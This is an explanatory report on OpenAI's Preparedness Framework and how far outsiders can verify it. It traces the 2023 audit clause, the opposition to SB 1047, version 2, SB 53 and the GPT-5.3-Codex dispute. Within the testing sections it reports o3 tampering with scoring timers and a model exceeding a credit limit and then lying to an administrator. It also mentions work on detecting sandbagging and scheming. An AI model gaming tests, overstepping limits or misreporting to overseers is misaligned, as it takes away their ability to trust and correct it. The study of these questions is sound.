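# OpenAI's stance on external verification of its Preparedness Framework commitments

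## The 2023 audit promise and the 2024 letter against SB 1047

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding when one of its AI models is too dangerous to release, or even to develop further, without stronger protections. OpenAI published a beta version on 18 December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI wrote it, applies it and can change it. Since 2023, the company has taken several positions on how far outsiders should be able to check that it follows the policy.

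OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in harm or severely injure or kill many people. OpenAI would track four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, roughly a model's ability to act, copy itself or improve itself without human help. In each area it would grade a model low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards ("mitigations"), and record the two grades in a table called the Scorecard. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower after mitigation, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower after mitigation.

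Nobody outside OpenAI has a vote at any stage of the Preparedness Framework process. An internal Preparedness team runs the tests and writes a monthly report. The evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel with expertise from across the company. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members in consultation with the board, and its chair sends leadership a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and the board of directors may reverse it. Leadership can also act without the SAG, and OpenAI noted that the group has no power to "filibuster".

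Outsiders can still check OpenAI's work in three ways, which are easy to confuse. In a capability evaluation, they test what a model can do. Government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain did this with OpenAI's o1 model, as the company reported in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). In a safeguard test, they try to defeat the protections around a model. OpenAI has put its models on public "jailbreak arenas", where people try to trick a model into breaking its rules. In a compliance audit, they examine the company itself, for example whether the SAG saw the test results before a release and whether leadership followed the group's advice. A model can pass every capability and safeguard test even if its maker skips steps in its own rulebook, so those tests would not reveal the lapse.

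### What OpenAI said about audits earlier in 2023

OpenAI endorsed independent audits before it had a Preparedness Framework. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay about its approach to artificial general intelligence, the company called it important that "efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems" and promised more detail later that year. It also thought that independent review before training a new system might become important "at some point". The essay does not specify what the auditors would examine.

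Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. In his written testimony, reproduced with a transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), he said that independent experts should validate OpenAI's approach to safety. He gave the example of the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group that had run a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman called for a set of safety standards, with specific tests for a model to pass before deployment, and independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the regulator. He also proposed a new federal agency, which Fortune (2025) described as one that would license and audit AI models.

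In that answer, Altman proposed that experts audit models to establish whether they met stated thresholds, which amounts to a capability evaluation with the force of law. He did not suggest to Kennedy that the experts also examine how a company reached its decisions.

### The audit clause in the beta

OpenAI detailed the audit promise in December 2023, in a single sentence under the heading "Accountability" near the end of the beta Preparedness Framework. Almost every phrase in that sentence settles a question about the audits or leaves one open.

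OpenAI said that "Scorecard evaluations (and corresponding mitigations)" "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties". This covers the tests behind each grade and the safeguards that lower a grade. The commitment has no hedge such as "may" or "where appropriate", but OpenAI did not define "qualified" or "independent", and set no rule on who chooses or pays the auditor.

The audit's purpose is "to ensure accurate reporting of results". If OpenAI grades a model medium for cybersecurity, for example, the auditor has to find out whether the tests support that grade. Either "reproducing findings" or "reviewing methodology to ensure soundness" would satisfy the clause, but the two methods differ greatly in what OpenAI has to hand over. OpenAI ran its own worst-case tests on versions of a model that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse and left without safeguards, and an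 auditor would need those same versions to reproduce the results. An auditor reviewing the methodology could, in principle, work from documents.

Audits would take place "at a cadence specified by the SAG", or when leadership or the board asked for one. The beta set no minimum interval between audits and no date for the first. By contrast, OpenAI undertook to repeat its own evaluations whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, and it recommended safety drills, which are rehearsals for an emergency, at least once a year. Audits also went through the usual process, in which the SAG's chair recommended, leadership decided and the board could overrule. So the executives whose reported results an auditor would check also decided when an audit happened, unless the board overruled them.

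Two worked examples at the back of the document describe a more ambitious role for audits. In one, a newly trained model reaches high risk in persuasion, safeguards bring it down to medium, and a third-party audit confirms the lower grade before OpenAI clears the model for deployment. In the other, staff forecast that a model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, and an audit confirms that the safeguards are good enough before development proceeds to that level. This is close to what the company had called for in February. But both examples include the proviso "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". OpenAI had some reason to include it, because the opening page had said that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk was far behind where it needed to be, and an immature science does not produce many auditors. But the proviso also meant that a model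 could go ahead without an audit if OpenAI judged that nobody suitable was available, and the clause itself did not make an audit a condition of release.

OpenAI also had no duty to publish. It arranged for its board and staff to see reports, decisions and "any audit trails", redacted where internal secrecy required, but made no such arrangement for the public.

The clause's largest gap is its scope. It provides for a check on reported results, which is a valuable part of a compliance audit, but does not cover the rest of the framework. An auditor who did everything in the clause could confirm each grade on the Scorecard without learning whether the monthly reports had reached the board, or whether leadership had released a model against the SAG's advice. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased that the framework existed and thought it better than he had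 expected, but he found it very vague in places and judged that it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit. For such a policy, outside scrutiny of OpenAI's conduct would be more useful than a second check of test scores.

No audit under the clause has come to light. In February 2025, before an international AI summit in Paris, OpenAI published an update on its safety commitments. It listed a network of outside experts who probe its models for weaknesses, rewards for people who report security flaws, work with the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, and the evaluations by the American and British institutes. It also described the SAG and a newer board committee with the authority to delay releases, but it did not mention an independent audit of the Scorecard. An audit could have taken place in private, since OpenAI had never committed to publishing one. But the company wrote the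 update to show progress on its commitments, so it would have been odd to leave out a finished audit.

METR ran tasks on o1 to measure its autonomy and its skill at AI research, and Apollo tested the same model for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes such work as "an additional layer of validation for key risks". Outside results that agree with OpenAI's own do support them, so this testing arguably did part of what an audit would do. But METR and Apollo were measuring the model, while the audit clause concerned whether OpenAI had measured soundly and reported accurately. OpenAI did not present their findings as an answer to that question. The clause stood in this form until April 2025, when OpenAI reworded it for version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*.

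### SB 1047 and its audit requirement

Meanwhile, California came close to making audits compulsory. At the end of August 2024, both houses of its legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied at first mainly to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a written "safety and security protocol", publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million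 of damage.

From 1 January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire a third-party auditor every year. Under the bill, the auditor had to follow professional best practice and a state agency's regulations, and had a right to unredacted material. The audit report had to cover the developer's steps to comply, any breaches, and the state of its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor had to sign the report, and the developer then had to publish it, redacting only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The developer also had to give the state's attorney general the full version on request. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something material faced civil penalties.

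SB 1047 called for a full compliance audit. The auditor would have checked, among other duties, whether the developer ensured that its protocol "is implemented as written", and the protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed it. Once a year, an outsider would have compared OpenAI's safety rules with its actual decisions and published the outcome. The beta clause contained none of this. Under both, however, the developer chose and hired its own auditor, which creates a familiar conflict of interest.

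### The letter of 21 August 2024

A week before the final votes, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier AI safely, and the intent behind some of the provisions, but he objected that California was the wrong government to act.

Much of Kwon's case concerned national security. The bill used safety protocols to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and gave enforcement and compliance responsibilities to the attorney general and a new state Board of Frontier Models. Kwon thought these subjects belonged with federal bodies that already had the expertise, and that states would dilute it by competing for the few qualified people. He preferred one set of federal rules to a "patchwork of state laws", and thought federal rules would also help the United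 States keep its lead over China. He warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that the federal government was acting, along with three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, one of which would give the new US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. He suggested that states could work on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

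Kwon's letter does not use the word "audit" or mention third-party checks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had already set out amendments to the bill that included third-party audits, which were then due to start in 2028.

Wiener answered the same day. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from his office, he said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the issue, but doubted that it would, and said California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for one from Washington. He called the threat of companies leaving a "tired argument" because the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, wherever their headquarters. His main claim, that the letter criticizes no provision, is nearly right. Kwon did criticize the provisions that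 made the attorney general and the new board enforcers, but not the duties they would enforce. Wiener named safety evaluations and the ability to shut a model down as the bill's core, and his statement did not mention the audits either.

Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied more sharply on 22 August. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature, they said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly. They argued that developers including OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's contents in voluntary commitments. The main difference was that SB 1047 would make companies "show the public that they are keeping these commitments" and hold them to account if they were not. If OpenAI resisted even that, its commitments might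 not be worth much. They also alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, which is the kind of lapse a compliance audit is meant to catch.

Saunders and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in protest and wrote as opponents of its leadership, but their central point does not depend on their motives, because anyone can compare the bill with the beta version of the Preparedness Framework. Kwon's letter of the day before does little to address that point. He had said that OpenAI shared the bill's goals and wanted the federal government to pursue them, but the former employees were asking who would check the company until the federal government did so.

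Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so its audit requirement never took effect. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". According to Wiener's office, the governor then convened an expert group on frontier models.

### From opposing the bill to opposing verification

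The letter is thin evidence that OpenAI had turned against outside verification. SB 1047 combined the audit with a shutdown requirement, identity checks on customers of large computing clusters, whistleblower protection, civil penalties and a new state board. A company could reject that package, or any state regulation of frontier models, and still be willing to accept an outside audit. OpenAI was also accepting other kinds of outside scrutiny at the time. On 29 August, eight days after the letter and on the day the Senate passed the bill, it announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute on research, testing and evaluation. That agreement fits Kwon's argument for federal expertise, although the results OpenAI later reported from this work covered the capabilities of two models and not the company's own conduct.

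The evidence on the other side consists mostly of things OpenAI did not ask for. Kwon opposed the bill and proposed no amendments. In their letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted this with the approach of Anthropic, a rival developer, which had requested changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Defeating the bill would also eliminate its audit requirement. Kwon proposed no replacement, and he did not present any of the federal measures he praised as a way to make developers submit to a compliance audit.

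It is safer to conclude only that in August 2024 OpenAI did not want California to impose these duties on it, and gave no sign that it valued the audit enough to try to save that part of the bill. Whether it would accept a compulsory audit under another law remained unclear until 2026, when it began to support state bills that required one.

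## 2025: the revised framework, shorter safety testing and criticism from former staff

OpenAI replaced the beta Preparedness Framework with version 2 on 15 April 2025 and dropped the promise of independent audits of its test results. The new version includes three provisions for outside scrutiny, each of which applies only if the company or its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides to use it.

The revision also changed what an auditor would have examined, because OpenAI replaced the four risk grades with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it could create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during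 development as well. The thresholds apply to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, although it had been the subject of one of the beta's two worked examples of an audit. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

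### The outside checks, clause by clause

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of test results | Independent third parties "will" audit evaluations and safeguards | No provision |
| Outside capability evaluations | OpenAI will continue to give researchers and governments access to models | OpenAI will work with third parties if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible" |
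| Outside safeguard tests | Part of the audit | OpenAI will work with third parties if it deems this warranted and high-quality testing is available |
| Expert opinion on the evidence | No provision | The SAG "may opt" to obtain it |
| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommended minimum | Deprioritised |
| Security controls | OpenAI's own security team assesses them | Third-party auditors regularly validate them for High models |

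Under version 2, a third party evaluates a model's capabilities only if OpenAI concludes that the deployment warrants it, a tester is available and the work is feasible. OpenAI did not define "feasible", so a tight release date might be enough to rule out a test. OpenAI also said it "may" seek outside tests of safeguards, particularly for models above the High threshold, so these tests are optional even for models whose release depends on the safeguards working.

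An expert opinion would be the closest equivalent to the audit in the beta framework. The experts would examine the evidence going to the SAG, much as an auditor could have reviewed OpenAI's methodology. But the SAG does not have to request an opinion, and OpenAI did not specifically promise to publish what the experts said.

None of the three provisions amounts to a compliance audit. OpenAI introduced them by saying that the public, governments and other companies should be able to "trust in our adherence to this policy", but it made the SAG itself responsible for overseeing adherence, working with the head of OpenAI's safety organisation.

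At the back of version 2, OpenAI listed twelve key changes. One was the replacement of regular safety drills with continuous red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks on its own safeguards. The list does not mention the audit clause, although the beta had set out the commitments to drills and audits on the same page. The end of the Scorecard may partly explain the omission, because the clause had provided for audits of "Scorecard evaluations" and OpenAI now used a document called a Capabilities Report. OpenAI had also come to regard the beta's method of measuring safeguards, rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, as flawed. These were reasons to reword the clause but not to drop it, since an auditor could check a Capabilities Report as readily as a Scorecard.

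OpenAI did keep one kind of audit. It requires third-party auditors to validate its security controls regularly for models at the High threshold, and it promised to summarise the findings publicly. This commitment is firmer than anything on security in the beta, but it is also easier to make because OpenAI aligns its security with established standards, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, that firms already audit companies against. No comparable standard existed for judging whether a developer had measured a model's biological capabilities correctly. A security audit shows whether outsiders could steal or tamper with a model, but it does not assess whether OpenAI should have released it.

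### OpenAI's reasons and its internal checks

OpenAI gave four reasons for the revision. It expected stronger models to need safeguards that took more planning, it was releasing models more often, more companies were building frontier models, and it had learned from a year of applying the beta. None of these reasons directly concerns audits, but the pace of releases affects all outside testing. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated evaluations to keep up. Experts would still do occasional "deep dives" to confirm that the automated tests measured the right things, and these could include outside evaluators.

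Most of the remaining checks are internal. OpenAI promised to document the reports the SAG receives, the group's decisions and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. OpenAI promised to investigate and correct these. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and reverse decisions.

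The board's position is weaker in some respects than it was under the beta. The beta provided for directors to receive a monthly report and other documents without having to ask, and for leadership to consult them on appointments to the SAG. Version 2 contains neither arrangement. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can require more information, but this helps only if its members know what to ask for.

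The revised framework promised more public disclosure. OpenAI committed to publishing, with each major release, the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead, along with details of the safeguards for any model above the High threshold, though it can redact or summarise this material. Outsiders can therefore compare OpenAI's account of a launch with its rules, which the beta did not guarantee, but OpenAI still writes that account. It did not promise to disclose staff reports of violations that it had confirmed.

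### The reporting on testing time

Four days before version 2 appeared, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story, the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that staff and outside groups had recently received just days for evaluations, which had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* put the testing time at six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. A current tester told the Financial Times that this was the time to be "more cautious, not less".

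OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. This is a fair answer for tests that OpenAI already knows how to run, but a weaker one for tests by outside groups, who have to learn how a new model behaves before deciding what to look for.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but OpenAI soon published its own figure. On 16 April it released o3 and o4-mini, the first models to go through version 2. OpenAI (2025) stated in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a major model, that METR's work on the two models spanned 15 days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's statement that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step.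 METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

Some reporters took this to mean that METR had less time with o3 than with OpenAI's earlier model o1. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* includes a correction dated 27 April clarifying that METR had not meant that. Later in 2025, METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

The documents support part of the Financial Times story. Fifteen days for two models is days rather than months, but it is longer than the "less than a week" that some testers described, a figure that still rests on anonymous accounts. The GPT-5 figure shows that the time available did not keep shrinking. OpenAI's system card doesn't say how long Apollo Research spent testing o3 and o4-mini for deception.

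OpenAI also used outside testers more widely than version 2 required. Besides METR and Apollo, the security firm Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes examined the models before release, even though the SAG had found that neither model reached the High threshold in any area.

### Why time limits what an outsider can verify

A dangerous capability found in a short test is still a valid finding, but if a tester finds none, the model may lack the ability or the tester may have needed better prompts, tools or scaffolds. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI accepted that any single round of testing gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model might do in real use. Shorter tests lower that bound, so their results understate the model's abilities by more.

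METR's work on o3 shows what testers spend time on. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its estimate was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. But o3 sometimes cheated. In one task, which was to make a piece of graphics-chip code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR scored successful cheating of this kind as zero. An automated test that accepted the recorded times would have scored it as excellent work, so someone has to notice the cheating and correct for it.

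Other doubts would have remained even with more time. METR saw no sign that o3 was sandbagging, or deliberately hiding its abilities, but could not be sure of detecting this from the model's outputs alone, and thought reliable detection would probably require access to its internal reasoning. METR had also tested earlier checkpoints, or unfinished versions of the models, so its results did not strictly describe the ones OpenAI released. It concluded that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model, and that developers should also have models tested during development.

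Short tests can still uncover important behaviour. Apollo gave a model 100 computing credits for a task that needed more and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and, when a system administrator asked about it, falsely said it had stayed within the original amount. Neither METR nor Apollo concluded that the models were likely to cause a catastrophe through the behaviours they had tested. But late tests leave little time to act on the results, so a finding that arrives days before a launch will probably only be reported in the system card.

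### The argument that self-governance had failed

Several people who had worked at OpenAI or sat on its board argued that the company could not be relied on to regulate itself. In a May 2024 essay in The Economist, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley wrote that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and called for government regulation. Both had left the board after it removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and he returned within days. They had seen how hard it was for the board to enforce a decision against him. But they were also parties to that dispute, and their essay focuses more on incentives than on broken safety rules.

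There is good evidence of commercial pressure. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leadership over safety strategy, and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. OpenAI also allowed for competition in version 2, which lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Such pressure gives a company a motive to cut corners, but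 it does not prove that OpenAI released a model that its framework should have stopped, and the accounts of shortened testing do not identify one.

Critics don't need inside knowledge to complain that OpenAI can rewrite its own rules. Changes go through the company's usual internal process, in which nobody outside has a say. OpenAI had a reasonable case for keeping the rules flexible, because the science was young and a rule that made sense in 2023 could be useless two years later. But OpenAI weakened that case by not announcing that it had dropped the audit clause.

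Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found a similar omission. Version 2 of the framework no longer required tests on fine-tuned models, but OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention this, and he accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a purpose, and an attacker could use it to make a model better at, say, designing pathogens. The beta framework had committed OpenAI to testing models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Under version 2, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, using the best available settings and scaffolds, and matches the method to the access an attacker is likely to have. Its example of when to fine-tune is a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) it intends to release.

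Adler was right that OpenAI had dropped the general requirement. The change log mentions "more detail" on testing methods and does not describe anything as a reduction. It is harder to say whether the tests became less safe. An attacker who can reach a model only through OpenAI's website cannot fine-tune it, and version 2 calls for a new assessment if OpenAI starts to offer customers fine-tuning that makes its earlier reports out of date. But someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them, so the change makes OpenAI's assessment depend more on its security.

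Outsiders can detect some breaches of OpenAI's rules, although critics also argued that only insiders can. Adler's complaint rested on a comparison of two published documents that anyone could have made, and outsiders can also notice a missing system card. They cannot see whether leadership overrode the SAG or whether a test took place before or after a decision. For breaches like those, the public depends on employees speaking up, as William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo did in their 2024 letter about SB 1047.

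### The OpenAI Files

Two campaigning nonprofits, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled such accounts in *The OpenAI Files* (2025), published on 18 June. It covers conflicts of interest, transparency and safety, OpenAI's planned restructuring, and its chief executive's integrity. Fortune (2025) called the two groups tech watchdogs. According to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the compilation drew on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees.

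Its claims vary in how well they are supported. OpenAI had publicly announced its plan to remove the cap on investors' returns, originally set at no more than 100 times their investment. It also reports restrictive non-disclosure agreements and threats to the equity of departing staff, which matter for verification because they could silence the only people able to report a hidden breach. The finding that OpenAI had a pattern of putting product launches ahead of responsible development is an interpretation of many separate events. The claim that Altman had repeatedly lied to board members is an allegation by an opponent, Sacha Haworth, the director of the Tech Oversight Project.

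The two groups wanted OpenAI to keep the profit cap, put its mission first and accept "robust oversight mechanisms" to uphold its past commitments. An independent compliance audit would fit that last demand, but the press release contains no mention of one and no response from OpenAI. Gathering testimony after the event is a poor substitute for an audit, because former employees choose what to report and their information may be out of date. An auditor could examine every launch decision, including those that OpenAI handled well.

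### Whether version 2 guarantees anything

An audit against version 2 would also be limited because the document firmly requires little. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the text using a method from design research for studying what an object allows or pushes its users to do. They sorted its provisions by strength. Someone can get around a "request", for example, but not a "demand". They also compared OpenAI's tracked areas with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that OpenAI requested some evaluation in three, requested research in three more, and demanded evaluation in none.

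Coggins and colleagues' finding that the chief executive can override the SAG follows directly from the text, though he already had that power under the beta. Their argument that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities for severe harm is less convincing. They infer this largely from the removal of the "low" and "medium" grades, but the beta had already allowed OpenAI to release medium-risk models, and OpenAI released o1 with that rating.

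The paper's claim that version 2 guarantees nothing depends partly on its definition of a demand. The paper notes that the framework is only a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could make demands. The beta's statement that third parties "will" audit its results was also a request by that definition. The change in wording still matters, because if a company says it will have an audit and none takes place, outsiders can call that a broken promise. A company that says it will bring in outside testers when it deems this warranted can decline every time and still comply.

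Coggins and colleagues examined only OpenAI's leadership, the SAG and the board, so they did not grade the clauses on outside testers. On their scale, "may opt" would presumably count as permission, which is even weaker than a request. They concluded that the public could not rely on developers to regulate themselves. An audit would be a demand in their sense only if someone other than OpenAI had the power to enforce it.

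## 2026: OpenAI moves to supporting required audits

In January 2026, the institute AVERI published a detailed proposal for auditing AI companies. AVERI's leader, Miles Brundage, had earlier led policy work at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, along with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would need "deep, secure access to non-public information".

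The standards include the company's own published policies, so the definition covers compliance audits, unlike the audit clause in the beta Preparedness Framework. An auditor would read governance records and interview staff, and could find out whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had seen the evidence before a launch. The proposal also covers models a company uses only internally.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor takes on trust. They consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At that level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reports on a particular system. For the leading companies, they set a near-term goal of AAL-2, where the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's word and examines risks across the whole organisation.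 At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Checking whether OpenAI's leadership had followed its own rules would require something like AAL-2.

OpenAI had promised "independent" auditors in 2023 without defining the word. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the company and to observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An audit's conclusions would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held, which could happen within days.

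Some contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could carry out such audits and so have an interest in the idea. But the paper also discusses the drawbacks. Higher levels of assurance cost more, and if only some companies accept audits, the careful ones bear a cost that their rivals avoid. Auditors also need a clear standard to check against, and in February 2026 OpenAI conceded that one of its rules was ambiguous.

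### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The rule concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for models at this level that OpenAI uses internally on a large scale. These safeguards protect against the model itself, for example if it deceives its developers or sabotages their safety research. The Midas Project, one of the two groups behind *The OpenAI Files*, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

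Read literally, the framework required the safeguards as soon as OpenAI used a High model widely inside the company. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a narrower reading. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, and a spokesperson told Nolan the company was confident it had complied with the law.

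The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in version 2, but in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. OpenAI warned there that a model with long-range autonomy that could get round its controls might compromise OpenAI's ability to track all other risks. Misalignment safeguards address that danger, so OpenAI may well have had the combination in mind. But the instruction itself, where readers would naturally look for what OpenAI had promised, contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI could have amended the framework before launching the model, but it explained its reading only at launch.

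Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on proxies and on the judgement of its own experts, including the SAG. The outside results in the system card point in different directions:

- The security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations.
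- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis.
- Apollo found strong sabotage skills in simple simulations, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's case for not needing the safeguards was an argument of that type.

If the literal reading is right, OpenAI probably broke its rule. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not have been enough for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

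OpenAI itself decided which reading of the rule applied, since its leadership still had the final say on the SAG's recommendations. Irregular, Apollo and the American institute had all examined the model, but none of them was responsible for interpreting the rule. An auditor with access to the SAG's records could have learned how the group understood the rule before the launch and when OpenAI noticed the problem.

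### What SB 53 requires

The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires major AI companies to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about their compliance. It defines catastrophic risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, Nolan reported, and penalties could run into millions of dollars. The law applies to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026).

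SB 53 does not require an independent audit. SB 1047, the bill OpenAI opposed in 2024, would have required one. SB 53 makes a company's voluntary rules legally binding but leaves the state to discover any breach. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the rule and the system card. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

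In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It serves as OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote that it "may solicit" the views of external experts. These could include independent evaluations, stress tests of safeguards and expert opinions for the SAG, all of which were already optional under version 2.

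OpenAI committed more firmly to assessing the new framework at least once every 12 months. It will consider whether the document is still adequate and, for the European code, draw up a plan to correct any failure to adhere to it. The assessment is partly a compliance check, but OpenAI carries it out itself.

Having two documents may also narrow what California can enforce. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The disputed instruction on misalignment safeguards is in that document. The Frontier Governance Framework instead has a more general rule against deploying models whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose again, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not cover the instruction. The state could reply that OpenAI itself says the two documents "together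 describe" its practices.

### The breach, Astra and the promised rewrite

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools, KQED reported. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to meet the criteria for Critical cyber capability, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, read the framework the same way. The classification mattered because version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

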